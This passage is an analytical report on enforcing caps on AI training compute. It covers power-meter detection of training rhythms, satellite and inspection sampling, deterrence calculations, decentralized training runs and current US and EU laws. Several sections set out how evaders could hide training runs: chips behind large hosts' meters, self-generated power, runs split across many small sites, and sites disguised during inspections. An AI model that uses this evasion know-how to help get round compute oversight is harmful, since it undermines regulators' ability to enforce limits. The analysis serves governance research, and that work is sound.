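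The rhythm of a real run drifts, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrow a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves that can follow a drifting signal. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

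score = (total signal strength along the path − penalty × total change in frequency) ÷ number of frames

A frequency's strength is how far it stands out from the typical level in its frame, on a logarithmic scale. Training produces a strong signal at nearly the same frequency from frame to frame, so it scores high. In an irregular pattern, the strongest frequency keeps changing, so a path that follows it has to keep jumping, and the penalty for jumping lowers its score.

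Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on simulated data centers in which one large job took 90% of the power and several small training and fine-tuning jobs took the rest. They set the alarm level to give false alarms on 1% of recordings when the large job was serving users. When the large job was training and the operator did not try to hide it, the method flagged at least 96% of recordings at every amount of drift they tried. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

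A meter produces 288 five-minute recordings a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording would mean about three false alarms a day at each data center. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this number by combining evidence from many recordings. Their combined test raised a false alarm in only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection falls to 33%. Ordinary smart meters, which store a total every 15 minutes, are much too slow, so the enforcer would have to install its own meter at each data center. The method therefore works for declared sites, or for suspicious ones the enforcer has already found, but not for a national search.

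The results also depend heavily on the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues took the pattern for training from published measurements, but they made up the pattern for serving users and have not checked it against a real data center. Some ordinary work, such as processing a large batch of requests together, also has a regular rhythm and would trigger the alarm. Another study they cite separated training from other work with 97% accuracy on real hardware, but it used a very fast probe on a chip's power cables, so an inspector would have to open the server.

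The rhythm shows that a training run is under way, but it doesn't show how much compute the run has used, which is what a cap limits. Under MIRI's agreement, for example, small training runs would remain legal, and the method would detect those too. It could catch a data center that falsely claims to do no training, but to tell a legal run from a forbidden one, the enforcer would also need to know how many chips the run used and for how long.

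### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites nobody has tried to hide remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They think a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips is still possible, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Violating a 10^27 cap takes at least 20,000 chips, so the site should still be visible to satellites. A patient violator of a 10^26 cap needs only 2,000 chips, too few for satellites to detect reliably. Satellites therefore stop being sufficient somewhere between caps of 10^27 and 10^26, and at 10^25 or lower they would help only against unusually large or hurried violators.

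The lowest cap that satellites can help enforce will also gradually rise as chips become more efficient, because satellite images show cooling equipment and not chips. Newer liquid-cooled chips already do about 1.7 times as much computing as H100s with the same power, so a site of the same size and appearance can do more computing.

### Searching from abroad and at home

Parshall's figure of 16 chips is about 600 times smaller than 10,000, mainly because the two analyses assume different observers. Koopmanschap and Barten give most weight to satellites, which a government can use over another country without its permission. Parshall assumes a government searching its own territory, with access to the grid and to meters it can trust. A local utility can easily detect some sites that a foreign government cannot.

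They also disagree about what electricity data can show. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a 100-chip site could not be picked out from millions of commercial customers with similar loads, even if utilities cooperate. I find Parshall more convincing on this point. Fewer than a million American commercial buildings average even 25 kW, a quarter of what 100 chips use excluding cooling. Very few of the larger buildings measured so far have a load as steady as the chips' load. Koopmanschap and Barten mention steady loads but did not measure how common they are.

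Parshall's result uses only American data and covers only sites that are connected to the public grid and have their own meter. Finding other sites depends more on inspections. Within those limits, a government could search its own country for sites that could be used to exceed a cap of about 10^24 FLOP, while a foreign government relying on satellites could do so only for caps well above 10^26 FLOP.

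An international cap below about 10^26 therefore depends on each government's willingness to search its own territory honestly. Grid data would work well against a private company in a country that wants to enforce the cap, but they would be of little use to outsiders if the government were running the hidden site, because it could also control the meters and records. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how countries such as the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might find some hidden sites, but nobody has published an estimate of how small a site they could detect.

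### Privacy of meter data

Domestic searches are more intrusive than satellite images because they use records about individual customers. Parshall notes that collecting data directly from customers' meters raises legal and privacy concerns in some jurisdictions, but does not examine them. The US Constitution protects businesses less than homes against searches, and officials can sometimes get an administrative warrant to inspect commercial premises. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued over Sacramento's customer lists, but those lists covered households.

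How much this matters depends on the cap. At 10^24 FLOP, the smallest site that could break the cap has about 20 chips and would be very conspicuous in a house, so an enforcer could screen only businesses' meters. It could also use only average load and load factor, which reveal much less about activity in a building than second-by-second readings.

Two H100s are enough to reach a cap of 10^23 FLOP, and with cooling they use about 3.2 kW. Many homes use as much, and it is below even the level at which Sacramento reported its customers to the police. The enforcer would have to collect data on millions of households, where privacy protection is strongest, and most of the homes it flagged would be innocent. At 10^22 FLOP, a single H100 would hardly stand out from an ordinary household's use, so searching meter records would be practically useless.

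## Calculations of how many inspections each cap requires

Meter readings can flag a suspicious building, but inspectors have to go inside to find out what is there. They can't check every chip and building, so they would check a random sample large enough to give a good chance of catching a violation. The sample size depends on the cap, and the calculation differs for declared chips and hidden sites.

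### Sampling declared chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to check declared chips without watching them continuously. About once every ten days, at a random moment, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It also stores a hash of the copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the copy. The chip's owner keeps a record of every training run, including its settings, its data and intermediate versions of the model.

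Inspectors then pick chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The owner has to show which training run produced each hash. A computer cluster that both sides trust then repeats parts of that run to check whether it leads to the copied numbers. The inspectors never see the model or the data. One copy from a forbidden run is enough to expose the run, so the inspectors need to pick only one of the chips involved.

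The chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in a run is the run's share of all chips:

share = size of run ÷ (FLOP per chip per day × days × number of chips)

A chip is useful as evidence only if it has made a copy during the run, and the chance of that is 95% over a month. Multiplying the share by 0.95 gives q, the chance that one sampled chip exposes the run. The chance that n sampled chips all miss it is (1 − q)^n. To bring this down to 10%, inspectors need

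n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − q) ≈ 2.3 ÷ q

If the cap falls tenfold, a run that breaks it can use a tenth as many chips. Then q also falls tenfold, and the sample has to be ten times as large.

Suppose the world has 20 million H100s, about the computing power sold by the end of 2025, and a forbidden run lasts a year. Shavit assumes that chips run at their full 16-bit speed, so each H100 performs 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. An efficient run with 8-bit numbers comes close to this. A run of 10^26 FLOP then occupies about 3,200 chips, or one in 6,300, and inspectors have to sample about 15,000 chips over the year for a 90% chance of catching it. A run of 10^24 FLOP occupies 32 chips, or one in 630,000, and inspectors have to sample 1.5 million chips for the same chance.

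The next table gives the result for each cap. It uses Shavit's assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which is more realistic if owners bring the chips to a central place.

| Cap (FLOP) | Chips to sample each year | Share of all chips | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,500 | 0.008% | 2 |
| 10^26 | 15,000 | 0.08% | 15 |
| 10^25 | 150,000 | 0.8% | 150 |
| 10^24 | 1.5 million | 8% | 1,500 |
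| 10^23 | 15 million | 76% | 15,000 |

For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's own estimate for a cap of 10^25 FLOP is 232 inspectors, because it assumes a stock of chips equivalent to 30 million H100s.

At a cap of 10^22, inspectors would have to check every chip several times a year. Sampling would then save little or nothing compared with monitoring every chip all the time, as in the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe. The work of continuous monitoring depends on the number of chips and hardly at all on the cap, so it sets an upper limit on the burden at declared sites. Under a high cap, sampling can keep the burden far below that limit.

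The sample also grows as the world adds chips, because a run of a given size is then a smaller share of the total. If the stock of chips kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, the sample would grow tenfold in two and a half years even if the cap stayed the same.

An evader gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip then goes through more rounds of sampling. Shavit calculates that making a run even 100 times longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%. Several companies could also share a forbidden run, perhaps under pressure from their government, so that each contributes only a few chips. To catch this, inspectors have to sample all companies, not only the ones they suspect.

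The scheme is less likely to catch runs that only slightly exceed the cap. A copy made before a run passes the cap is not evidence of a violation, so Shavit guarantees the stated chance of detection only for runs that reach twice the cap. Inspectors who want the same chance of catching smaller violations have to use half the cap in the calculation, which doubles the sample.

The table shows the staff needed for a system that nobody has built and that still has unsolved technical problems. Shavit knows of no reliable way for the chips' built-in software to tell training from other work, such as climate modeling, so owners would have to be allowed to exempt some chips. Nobody has yet shown that checking the owner's records can catch a determined forger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects evaders to be able to get around monitoring built into chips until research makes substantial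 progress.

### Searching for hidden sites

Parshall estimates how many building visits inspectors would need to make to find undeclared chips in the United States. He assumes that a steady load would reveal a site with its own electricity meter, so the evader puts the chips behind the meter of a larger business, the host. He also assumes that the extra load goes unnoticed if the host uses at least five times as much electricity as the chips. A site with 16 H100s needs a host that averages at least about 130 kW, and the United States has about 235,000 such potential hosts.

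To break a high cap with such small sites, the evader has to spread one run over many of them. Suppose that k of the N possible hosts contain a hidden site and that inspectors visit V hosts at random. One site escapes with probability 1 − V/N, and all of them escape with probability of about (1 − V/N)^k. Setting this to 5% gives the number of visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one site:

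V = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

When k is large, the number of visits required is roughly 3N/k, so finding a tenth as many hidden sites takes ten times as many visits. Parshall gives the inspectors two years, the length of the longest training run worth starting under a halt, and divides the visits equally between the two years.

| Cap (FLOP) | Hidden sites with 16 chips | Visits per year | Visits per year if the size of the sites is unknown |
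|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^24 (not in Parshall) | 2 | 91,000 | 91,000–112,000 |

The last column covers a harder case, in which inspectors don't know whether they are looking for 16 chips or 2,000. They have to search for all sizes at once, including small sites inside very large hosts.

Evaders could use larger sites, but these would be easier to find because fewer places could hide them. A single site with 2,048 chips can reach 10^25 or even 10^26 FLOP in two years, but fewer than 1,000 American hosts are large enough to hide it, so inspectors would need 329 visits a year. Only about fifty industrial plants, such as refineries, steel mills and chemical works, use enough electricity to hide a whole 10^27 FLOP run in one place, and inspectors could visit them all.

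Parshall compares the results with the number of inspections the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes of American workplaces, which is about 30,000 a year. A cap of 10^26 would require less than a tenth as many. A cap of 10^25 would require about 80% as many, but if the size of the sites is unknown, it would require a third more than OSHA makes.

But OSHA's capacity is shrinking. Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026) reports that the agency had 736 inspectors in June 2025, down from 846 in February 2024. Inspections from April to September 2025 were 20% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to a letter quoted by the legal news site Mondaq. The government's 2026 budget proposal planned for 24,929 inspections in the fiscal year, according to the trade magazine ISHN.

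OSHA's 736 inspectors make about 34 visits each. At that pace, the search would take about 80 inspectors for a cap of 10^26 and about 700 for a cap of 10^25, nearly as many as OSHA has. These figures are rough, because looking for a rack of servers may well be quicker than a full safety inspection.

### At 10^24 and below

Parshall stops at 10^25 FLOP, but his formula also works for lower caps. Rahman finds that two sites with 16 H100s each can reach 10^24 FLOP within two years, even over an ordinary internet connection. With two sites (k = 2), inspectors have to visit 78% of the 235,000 hosts over those two years, or 91,000 a year. A single site might just be enough if it used its chips very efficiently, and then inspectors would have to visit 95% of the hosts, or 112,000 a year. That is three to four times as many inspections as OSHA makes in a year.

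Lowering the cap from 10^27 to 10^26, or from 10^26 to 10^25, multiplies the number of visits by nine or ten. Lowering it from 10^25 to 10^24 multiplies the number by only about four, because by then inspectors are already visiting most of the hosts.

The burden still grows as the cap falls, because a smaller hidden site can fit in more buildings. By Parshall's rule, the two H100s needed for 10^23 FLOP could be hidden in the electricity use of any customer that averages 16 kW or more. That includes all 943,000 American commercial buildings above 25 kW and many smaller ones, so finding one site would take at least 450,000 visits a year. At 10^22, a single chip could be in almost any building, including a private home.

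I think random visits stop being realistic at a cap between 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. A government could in principle hire a few thousand inspectors, but they would have to enter most of the country's larger businesses every two years to find one or two rooms.

### Missed sites and other complications

All these figures assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. But the evader might switch them off or move them before the visit, or disguise them as ordinary office servers. If inspectors find the chips only half the time, a search for many sites takes twice as many visits, or 5,300 a year under a cap of 10^26 and 48,000 under a cap of 10^25.

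The increase is larger when there are only one or two sites, because inspectors must then visit every host repeatedly. Parshall calculates that the number of visits rises 2.9-fold for two sites and 4.6-fold for one. At 10^24, that would mean 260,000 visits a year for two sites and more than 500,000 for one. Even these figures are optimistic, because a site that fools one inspector will probably fool the next.

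The pool of 235,000 hosts may also be too small. It excludes every business that uses less than five times the electricity of the hidden site, on the assumption that meter data would reveal the extra load at those businesses. Parshall tested a rule on 804 real meters that flagged any meter whose monthly consumption rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. When he added the load of a hidden site to the smaller businesses, the rule missed 17% to 26% of the sites.

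There are three to seven times as many of these smaller businesses as large hosts, so the missed sites would roughly double the number of visits. Inspections that succeed half the time would double it again, to about four times the number in the table, or about 10,000 visits a year at 10^26 and more than 90,000 at 10^25. The rule is very crude and most of the meters were on campuses, so a better rule might do well, but nobody has measured how well.

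Fewer inspections would be needed if the sites had slower internet connections. Parshall assumes one gigabit per second at each site. Rahman finds that at a tenth of that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs 34 sites, because the sites work together less efficiently. The formula then gives about 9,900 visits a year instead of 24,100.

The calculation covers only the United States, and nobody has published a count of possible hosts elsewhere. If an evader could choose among four times as many hosts by using several countries, inspectors would need to make four times as many visits and have the right to enter these buildings in every country. An evader would presumably prefer the country with the weakest inspections, and extra visits in other countries would not help there.

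Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. A site with 16 chips could run on an ordinary diesel generator, so the building's electricity meter would show almost nothing. Governments could hide many more chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 H100s.

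Even after finding the chips, an inspector has to show that they were part of a larger run, because MIRI's agreement lets anyone own 16 H100s without registering them. Rahman doubts that a regulator could always prove this. Inspectors would also find harmless clusters of the same size and have to clear each of them.

### How much detection is enough to deter

The 95% target is a choice. Parshall takes a condition from the theory of inspections, in which an evader weighs the gain from a successful violation against the penalty for getting caught. If P is the chance of getting caught, violating the cap is worthwhile only if P × penalty is smaller than (1 − P) × gain. To deter the evader, inspectors therefore need

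P > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough. Inspectors need a 90% chance if the gain is nine times the penalty, and a 95% chance if it is 19 times the penalty. The next table applies the visit formula to different targets, again for sites with 16 chips and inspections that never miss.

| Cap (FLOP) | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
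| 10^27 | 60 | 210 | 270 | 410 |
| 10^26 | 620 | 2,000 | 2,600 | 4,100 |
| 10^25 | 6,100 | 19,000 | 24,000 | 35,000 |
| 10^24 | 34,000 | 80,000 | 91,000 | 106,000 |

For caps down to 10^25 FLOP, lowering the cap tenfold requires nine or ten times as many inspections, while raising the chance of detecting a violation from 50% to 99% requires six or seven times as many. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, even a 50% chance of detection requires more inspections than OSHA makes.

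An evader's expected gain is hard to estimate. A company that expects a fine and a government that expects a decisive military advantage would need very different levels of deterrence. Parshall recommends a higher target when evaders believe a frontier model would benefit them greatly, but if they value it highly enough, no feasible number of visits will deter them. A heavier penalty may then be cheaper than more inspectors, if the threat is credible.

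The condition also assumes that an evader who gets caught loses the gain. This is true only if inspectors find the site in time, because people can copy a finished model without anyone noticing, as Shavit notes. If inspectors spread their visits evenly over the two years, they have a 77% chance of finding at least one of 131 sites by the halfway point. The chance is 63% with two sites and 47% with one.

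### Tips and chip records

Inspectors who have no information can only visit sites at random. Under a cap of 10^26, one random visit has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of hitting a hidden site, and under a cap of 10^24 the chance is about 1 in 120,000. Even a fairly unreliable tip gives inspectors a much better chance.

Electricity companies' searches for theft show what inspectors can achieve with better leads. The Spanish company Endesa made about 428,000 inspections in 2024 and found 71,000 cases of theft, a success rate of 17%. Tips from the public led to 17,500 inspections and more than 3,500 cases, or 20%. If tips about hidden chips were equally good, following up 14 tips about different sites would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site with hidden chips. A larger share of these tips would probably be mistaken, because hidden training sites would be very rare, while electricity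 theft is common.

The number of useful tips depends on how many people know about the run. Parshall estimates that each site with 16 chips needs a technician's visit about once a year. Electricians, internet providers and the host's own staff might also notice something. If two people at each site knew enough to report it, and each had a 1% chance of doing so within two years, the chance of at least one report would be 93% for 131 sites, 23% for 13 sites and 4% for two sites. These percentages are only illustrative, but informants would probably help much less at the same caps where random visits become unmanageable.

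*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblower programs and staff interviews among the methods closest to ready, since they need no new technology. It adds that nobody knows how well they would work, because this depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Intelligence agencies could also provide leads, although other countries might find these hard to check.

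Chip records reduce the number of buildings inspectors must consider. The number of visits is proportional to the number of those buildings, so if sales records ruled out nine in ten, the search at 10^24 would require 9,100 visits a year instead of 91,000. With a complete register, inspectors could start from the last known owner of each missing chip and might not need random visits. Today's records are far from complete. More than a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity has no traced owner, and inspectors would have to notice that 32 chips were missing.

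Rahman also discusses chips that regularly prove where they are by answering signals from nearby servers. The time a chip takes to answer gives an upper limit on its distance from the server. If thousands of chips stopped answering at once, the enforcer would know that something was wrong, but if only 32 among millions stopped, they could have broken down.

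## Training over the internet and on consumer hardware: the runs so far and their limits

The inspection figures above assume that an evader could use decentralized training to spread one run over as many as 1,313 small sites with ordinary internet connections. The largest published decentralized run, Covenant-72B, had only about 17 participants at a time and used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. But decentralized training has grown quickly since 2020, and its progress affects which sites are small enough for an enforcer to ignore.

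### Why training normally happens in one building

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split it across many chips. They also train several copies of the model at once, each on different data. After every step, the copies exchange the changes they have calculated and all make the same update, so they stay identical.

Training one model across many chips takes a very fast network. The links between servers in a cluster carry tens of gigabytes per second, and the links inside a server carry about ten times that (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues 2026, *Agora*). Internet connections are roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers, and messages over them take tens or hundreds of milliseconds instead of a few microseconds. Every chip also has to wait for the slowest one, so a single failure can stop the whole run. Even in Meta's purpose-built cluster,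 the training of Llama 3.1-405B stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if someone ignored all this and trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections:

time per exchange = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed

With 671 billion parameters, 32 bits for each and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange takes about eight days. The training would need 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

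### Exchanging less, and less often

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes, and all start the next round from the result. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites communicate 500 times less, and the finished model is only slightly worse.

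Developers can also shrink the data sent in each exchange by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing the data more than 146-fold. The sites in that run computed for 20 minutes and then took 70 seconds to exchange results, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a late-2024 run with a model a seventh of the size, the figure was about 82%.

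The quality of the model suffers as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI extends this to a factor of six for 10,000 sites. For n sites, that works out as

compute penalty ≈ 1.5^(log₈ n) ≈ n^0.195

For 1,313 sites, the penalty is about fourfold. A run of 10^27 FLOP would still break a cap at that level, but it would produce a model only about as good as one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a single building. This estimate extrapolates far beyond experiments with a few sites, so the true penalty could be quite different.

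Under DiLoCo, each site needs enough memory for the whole model, so a site with a single gaming card can train only small models. The company Pluralis instead splits the model, so that each participant holds only a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Participants have to communicate constantly, but communication shrinks relative to calculation as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that participants send and quadruples the calculation they do between messages.

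Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training because much of the work is generating answers, which separate computers can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In 2025, the startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to post-train an existing 32-billion-parameter model, producing INTELLECT-2. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they don't know whether decentralization was the cause. Better methods for decentralized training would probably affect a separate cap on post-training first.

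### The runs so far

The table lists the main public pre-training runs over the internet. The compute figures for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B are estimated from their parameter and token counts.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Data-center chips (H100s) |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | about 2.9 × 10^23 | Almost certainly data-center chips |
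| Covenant-72B | published March 2026 | 72 billion | about 4.8 × 10^23 | Data-center chips (B200s) |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Mostly consumer and workstation cards |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | about 7 × 10^20 | Data-center chips (A100s) |

Orion-100B was a test of the system. It had the largest model of these runs, and Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it the largest run of its kind, but its developers stopped it after two days to save money. By then it had used less than 10^22 FLOP, about a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute.

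Training one model across several of a company's own large data centers is different from training over the internet or on consumer hardware. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart and kept more than 96% of the speed of a single site. An enforcer would have little trouble finding either building, since each used about 1,500 chips for this run and the owner had no reason to hide them.

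### Consumer cards and data-center chips

Only Pluralis-8B used mostly consumer and workstation cards, though people often describe all these projects as training on home computers. Covenant-72B was open to anyone who could provide at least eight B200s, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. Eight B200s exceed MIRI's registration threshold, so every participant would have had to register.

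Even Pluralis-8B was less of a hobbyist project than it sounds. Of the contributors' machines, 55% had gaming cards, 23% had workstation cards, and 22% had the L40S, a data-center card. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times more than a gaming computer has, so I suspect many contributors were renting servers. If so, the rental companies would know who they were.

Pluralis also provided much of the computing. Its own machines, with 30% of the network's peak speed, handled the first and last parts of the model, and it ran 20 more machines for the parts in between. Contributors could fill only 60 places at a time.

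The whole network had a peak 16-bit speed equal to that of about 40 H100s, and the run took 40 days. By the chip formula, 40 H100s in one building would have finished in about 22 days. In a similar comparison, Avraham and colleagues put the network's efficiency at 63% of a normal cluster's. At the same pace, the network would have needed three and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The model's final error was slightly higher than that of a reference model trained in one cluster. That is a good result for a network whose machines kept joining and leaving, but the reference used the same compression and stopped after less than half as many steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the compression raised the error.

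Earlier projects had used consumer hardware too. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a training run that took volunteers 22 days and would have taken a server with eight older data-center chips more than three months. Pluralis also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards before its 2026 run. The number of cards is a poor measure of a run's size, though, because many of them may take part only briefly.

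### Which caps these runs have passed

Four of the five runs in the table passed 10^22 FLOP, MIRI's monitored threshold, and two of those, Consilience and Covenant-72B, also passed 10^23. None reached 10^24, though Covenant-72B would have needed only about twice as much compute to do so. Pluralis-8B, the one run that relied mostly on consumer and workstation cards, passed 10^22 but used less than a third of 10^23 FLOP.

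The resulting models are well behind the frontier. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama-2-70B from 2023. It did slightly worse than Llama-2-70B on some other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

Covenant-72B took a little over half as much compute as Llama-2-70B. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2023, a developer using the best methods in 2026 should have needed less than a tenth of Llama-2-70B's compute to match it. The people running these projects may have put their effort into networking rather than the best data and model design. In that case, a better-prepared developer could get a considerably stronger model from the same compute.

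### How much further they could grow

Epoch AI calculates that the training compute of the largest decentralized runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and late 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs recently grew about fivefold a year. The decentralized runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

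Slow connections probably won't prevent frontier-scale training over the internet. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques, and Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression alone could allow a run with about 64 times as much compute. It concludes that frontier-scale runs are likely to be technically feasible, although nobody has tested all the techniques together near that scale.

Getting enough chips is harder. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. Sustaining that rate for 100 days would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5 × 10^24 at the 24% utilization that Pluralis-8B achieved. Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training is a very different kind of computation, so even the lower figure may be too high.

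Bitcoin suggests a much higher limit. Its miners have equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same amount of money would buy enough AI hardware for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But miners invested that money because mining paid them directly. Covenant-72B also rewarded its participants through a blockchain, but on a far smaller scale.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI thinks that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that fast growth could last another three to six years. If they grew 20-fold a year, however, they would reach those sizes in about one to three years. Overall, Epoch AI considers such projects unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

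The latest runs support this judgment. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did roughly 15 months earlier, which is only about fivefold growth a year. GPT-6 Astra used about 2,000 times as much as Covenant-72B, so the gap to the frontier is wider than when Epoch AI measured it. Two runs are a poor basis for a trend, but fivefold a year seems a reasonable lower rate to use alongside Epoch AI's 20-fold. The next table shows how long it would take for training runs over the internet to grow to each cap at both rates, starting from Covenant-72B in March 2026.

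| Cap (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Years at 20-fold growth | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10^25 | 21 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 10^26 | 210 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 10^27 | 2,100 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

I would not rely on the lower rows, because they assume that the projects keep finding more hardware. Pluralis-8B received 3.3 million requests to join, but they came from only 612 internet addresses. If each address had contributed an RTX 5090 for a year, at the utilization the run achieved, the total would have been about 10^24 FLOP.

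An enforcer who relies on finding large data centers therefore can't enforce a cap below a certain level, as Epoch AI also points out. Public projects have already raised that level to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and it could reach 10^25 within a year or two.

### Does this undermine compute rules?

Kryś and colleagues worry that more people will be able to build powerful models and that authorities will find it harder to notice them. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies so that no single company sees enough computing to report it. The companies might detect this by comparing records, but they would have to share customer information, which makes monitoring more intrusive.

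Stopping a run could also be difficult. Machines left the Pluralis-8B run 607 times, and when a large group left at once, training recovered without anyone stepping in, so closing a few sites would not have ended it. But Pluralis operated the service that admitted every participant, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their results through one commercial storage company. A government could have ordered either company to stop. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralized yet, though some developers were aiming for that.

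*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade. It also cites a more radical objection by Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing. He thinks governing it would require total control over the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

Heim and Pilz, who made the 2023 survey of data centers, argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that such fears are overstated. They say only around a dozen companies own enough hardware to train a frontier model, even if they spread it over many sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing. Kryś and colleagues accept part of this. They write that low-communication methods change where the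 chips can be, but a developer still needs just as many.

Heim and Pilz's reply is convincing for a cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. It does not hold for a cap of 10^24, because a patient developer could reach that total with 20 H100s, and thousands of organizations could own or rent that many. Heim and Pilz also expected small sites to need large new fiber-optic cables, which would be easy to notice. Covenant-72B, a run of nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, did not need them, although frontier runs might. *Transformer* itself cautions that reinforcement learning could weaken the argument, because it requires less communication between chips.

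The cost of evasion also depends heavily on the cap. Rahman estimates that the hardware needed to exceed 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP using only clusters below the registration threshold would cost about $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion. These figures are extrapolations far beyond any tested scale, since even 10^25 FLOP is about 20 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The estimate for 10^26 FLOP is the least reliable.

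If these estimates are roughly right, raising the cap tenfold makes this kind of evasion about 20 times as expensive at the lower end and more than 100 times at the upper end. A start-up could afford the smallest sum, but only governments and very large companies could afford the largest. Rahman thinks the extra cost is unattractive to developers today because they can legally build an ordinary cluster, but that some might pay it if regulation blocked them from doing so.

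Most of the countermeasures he recommends don't depend on the size of any one site. They include chip registers, whistleblower programs, inspections, and forensic accounting to look for the purchases behind a run. He also recommends thresholds based on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. He thinks enforcers could still monitor decentralized training with such measures.

All the runs in the table were public, and their developers wanted attention. A project that recruits strangers over the internet would be hard to hide, because an enforcer can read the same announcements the volunteers do. A developer who wants to keep a run secret has to do without volunteers, obtain all the chips, and trust everyone who looks after them.

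## What draft agreements and laws demand at each level

Legislators and treaty drafters have had to specify who must report, whose chips must be registered and who may enter a building. Existing laws apply from 10^26 FLOP in two American states and from 10^25 FLOP in the EU. They regulate large training runs but don't forbid them. Proposed caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### Laws that regulate large runs

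California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days and also protects whistleblowers. Neither law limits the compute used in a training run or provides for inspectors in data centers.

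The EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews the rules of the EU, the US federal government and the UK, and finds that all three rely on compute figures from developers. None of the three has an independent technical way to check those figures or to detect a developer who splits up a run to stay below the threshold.

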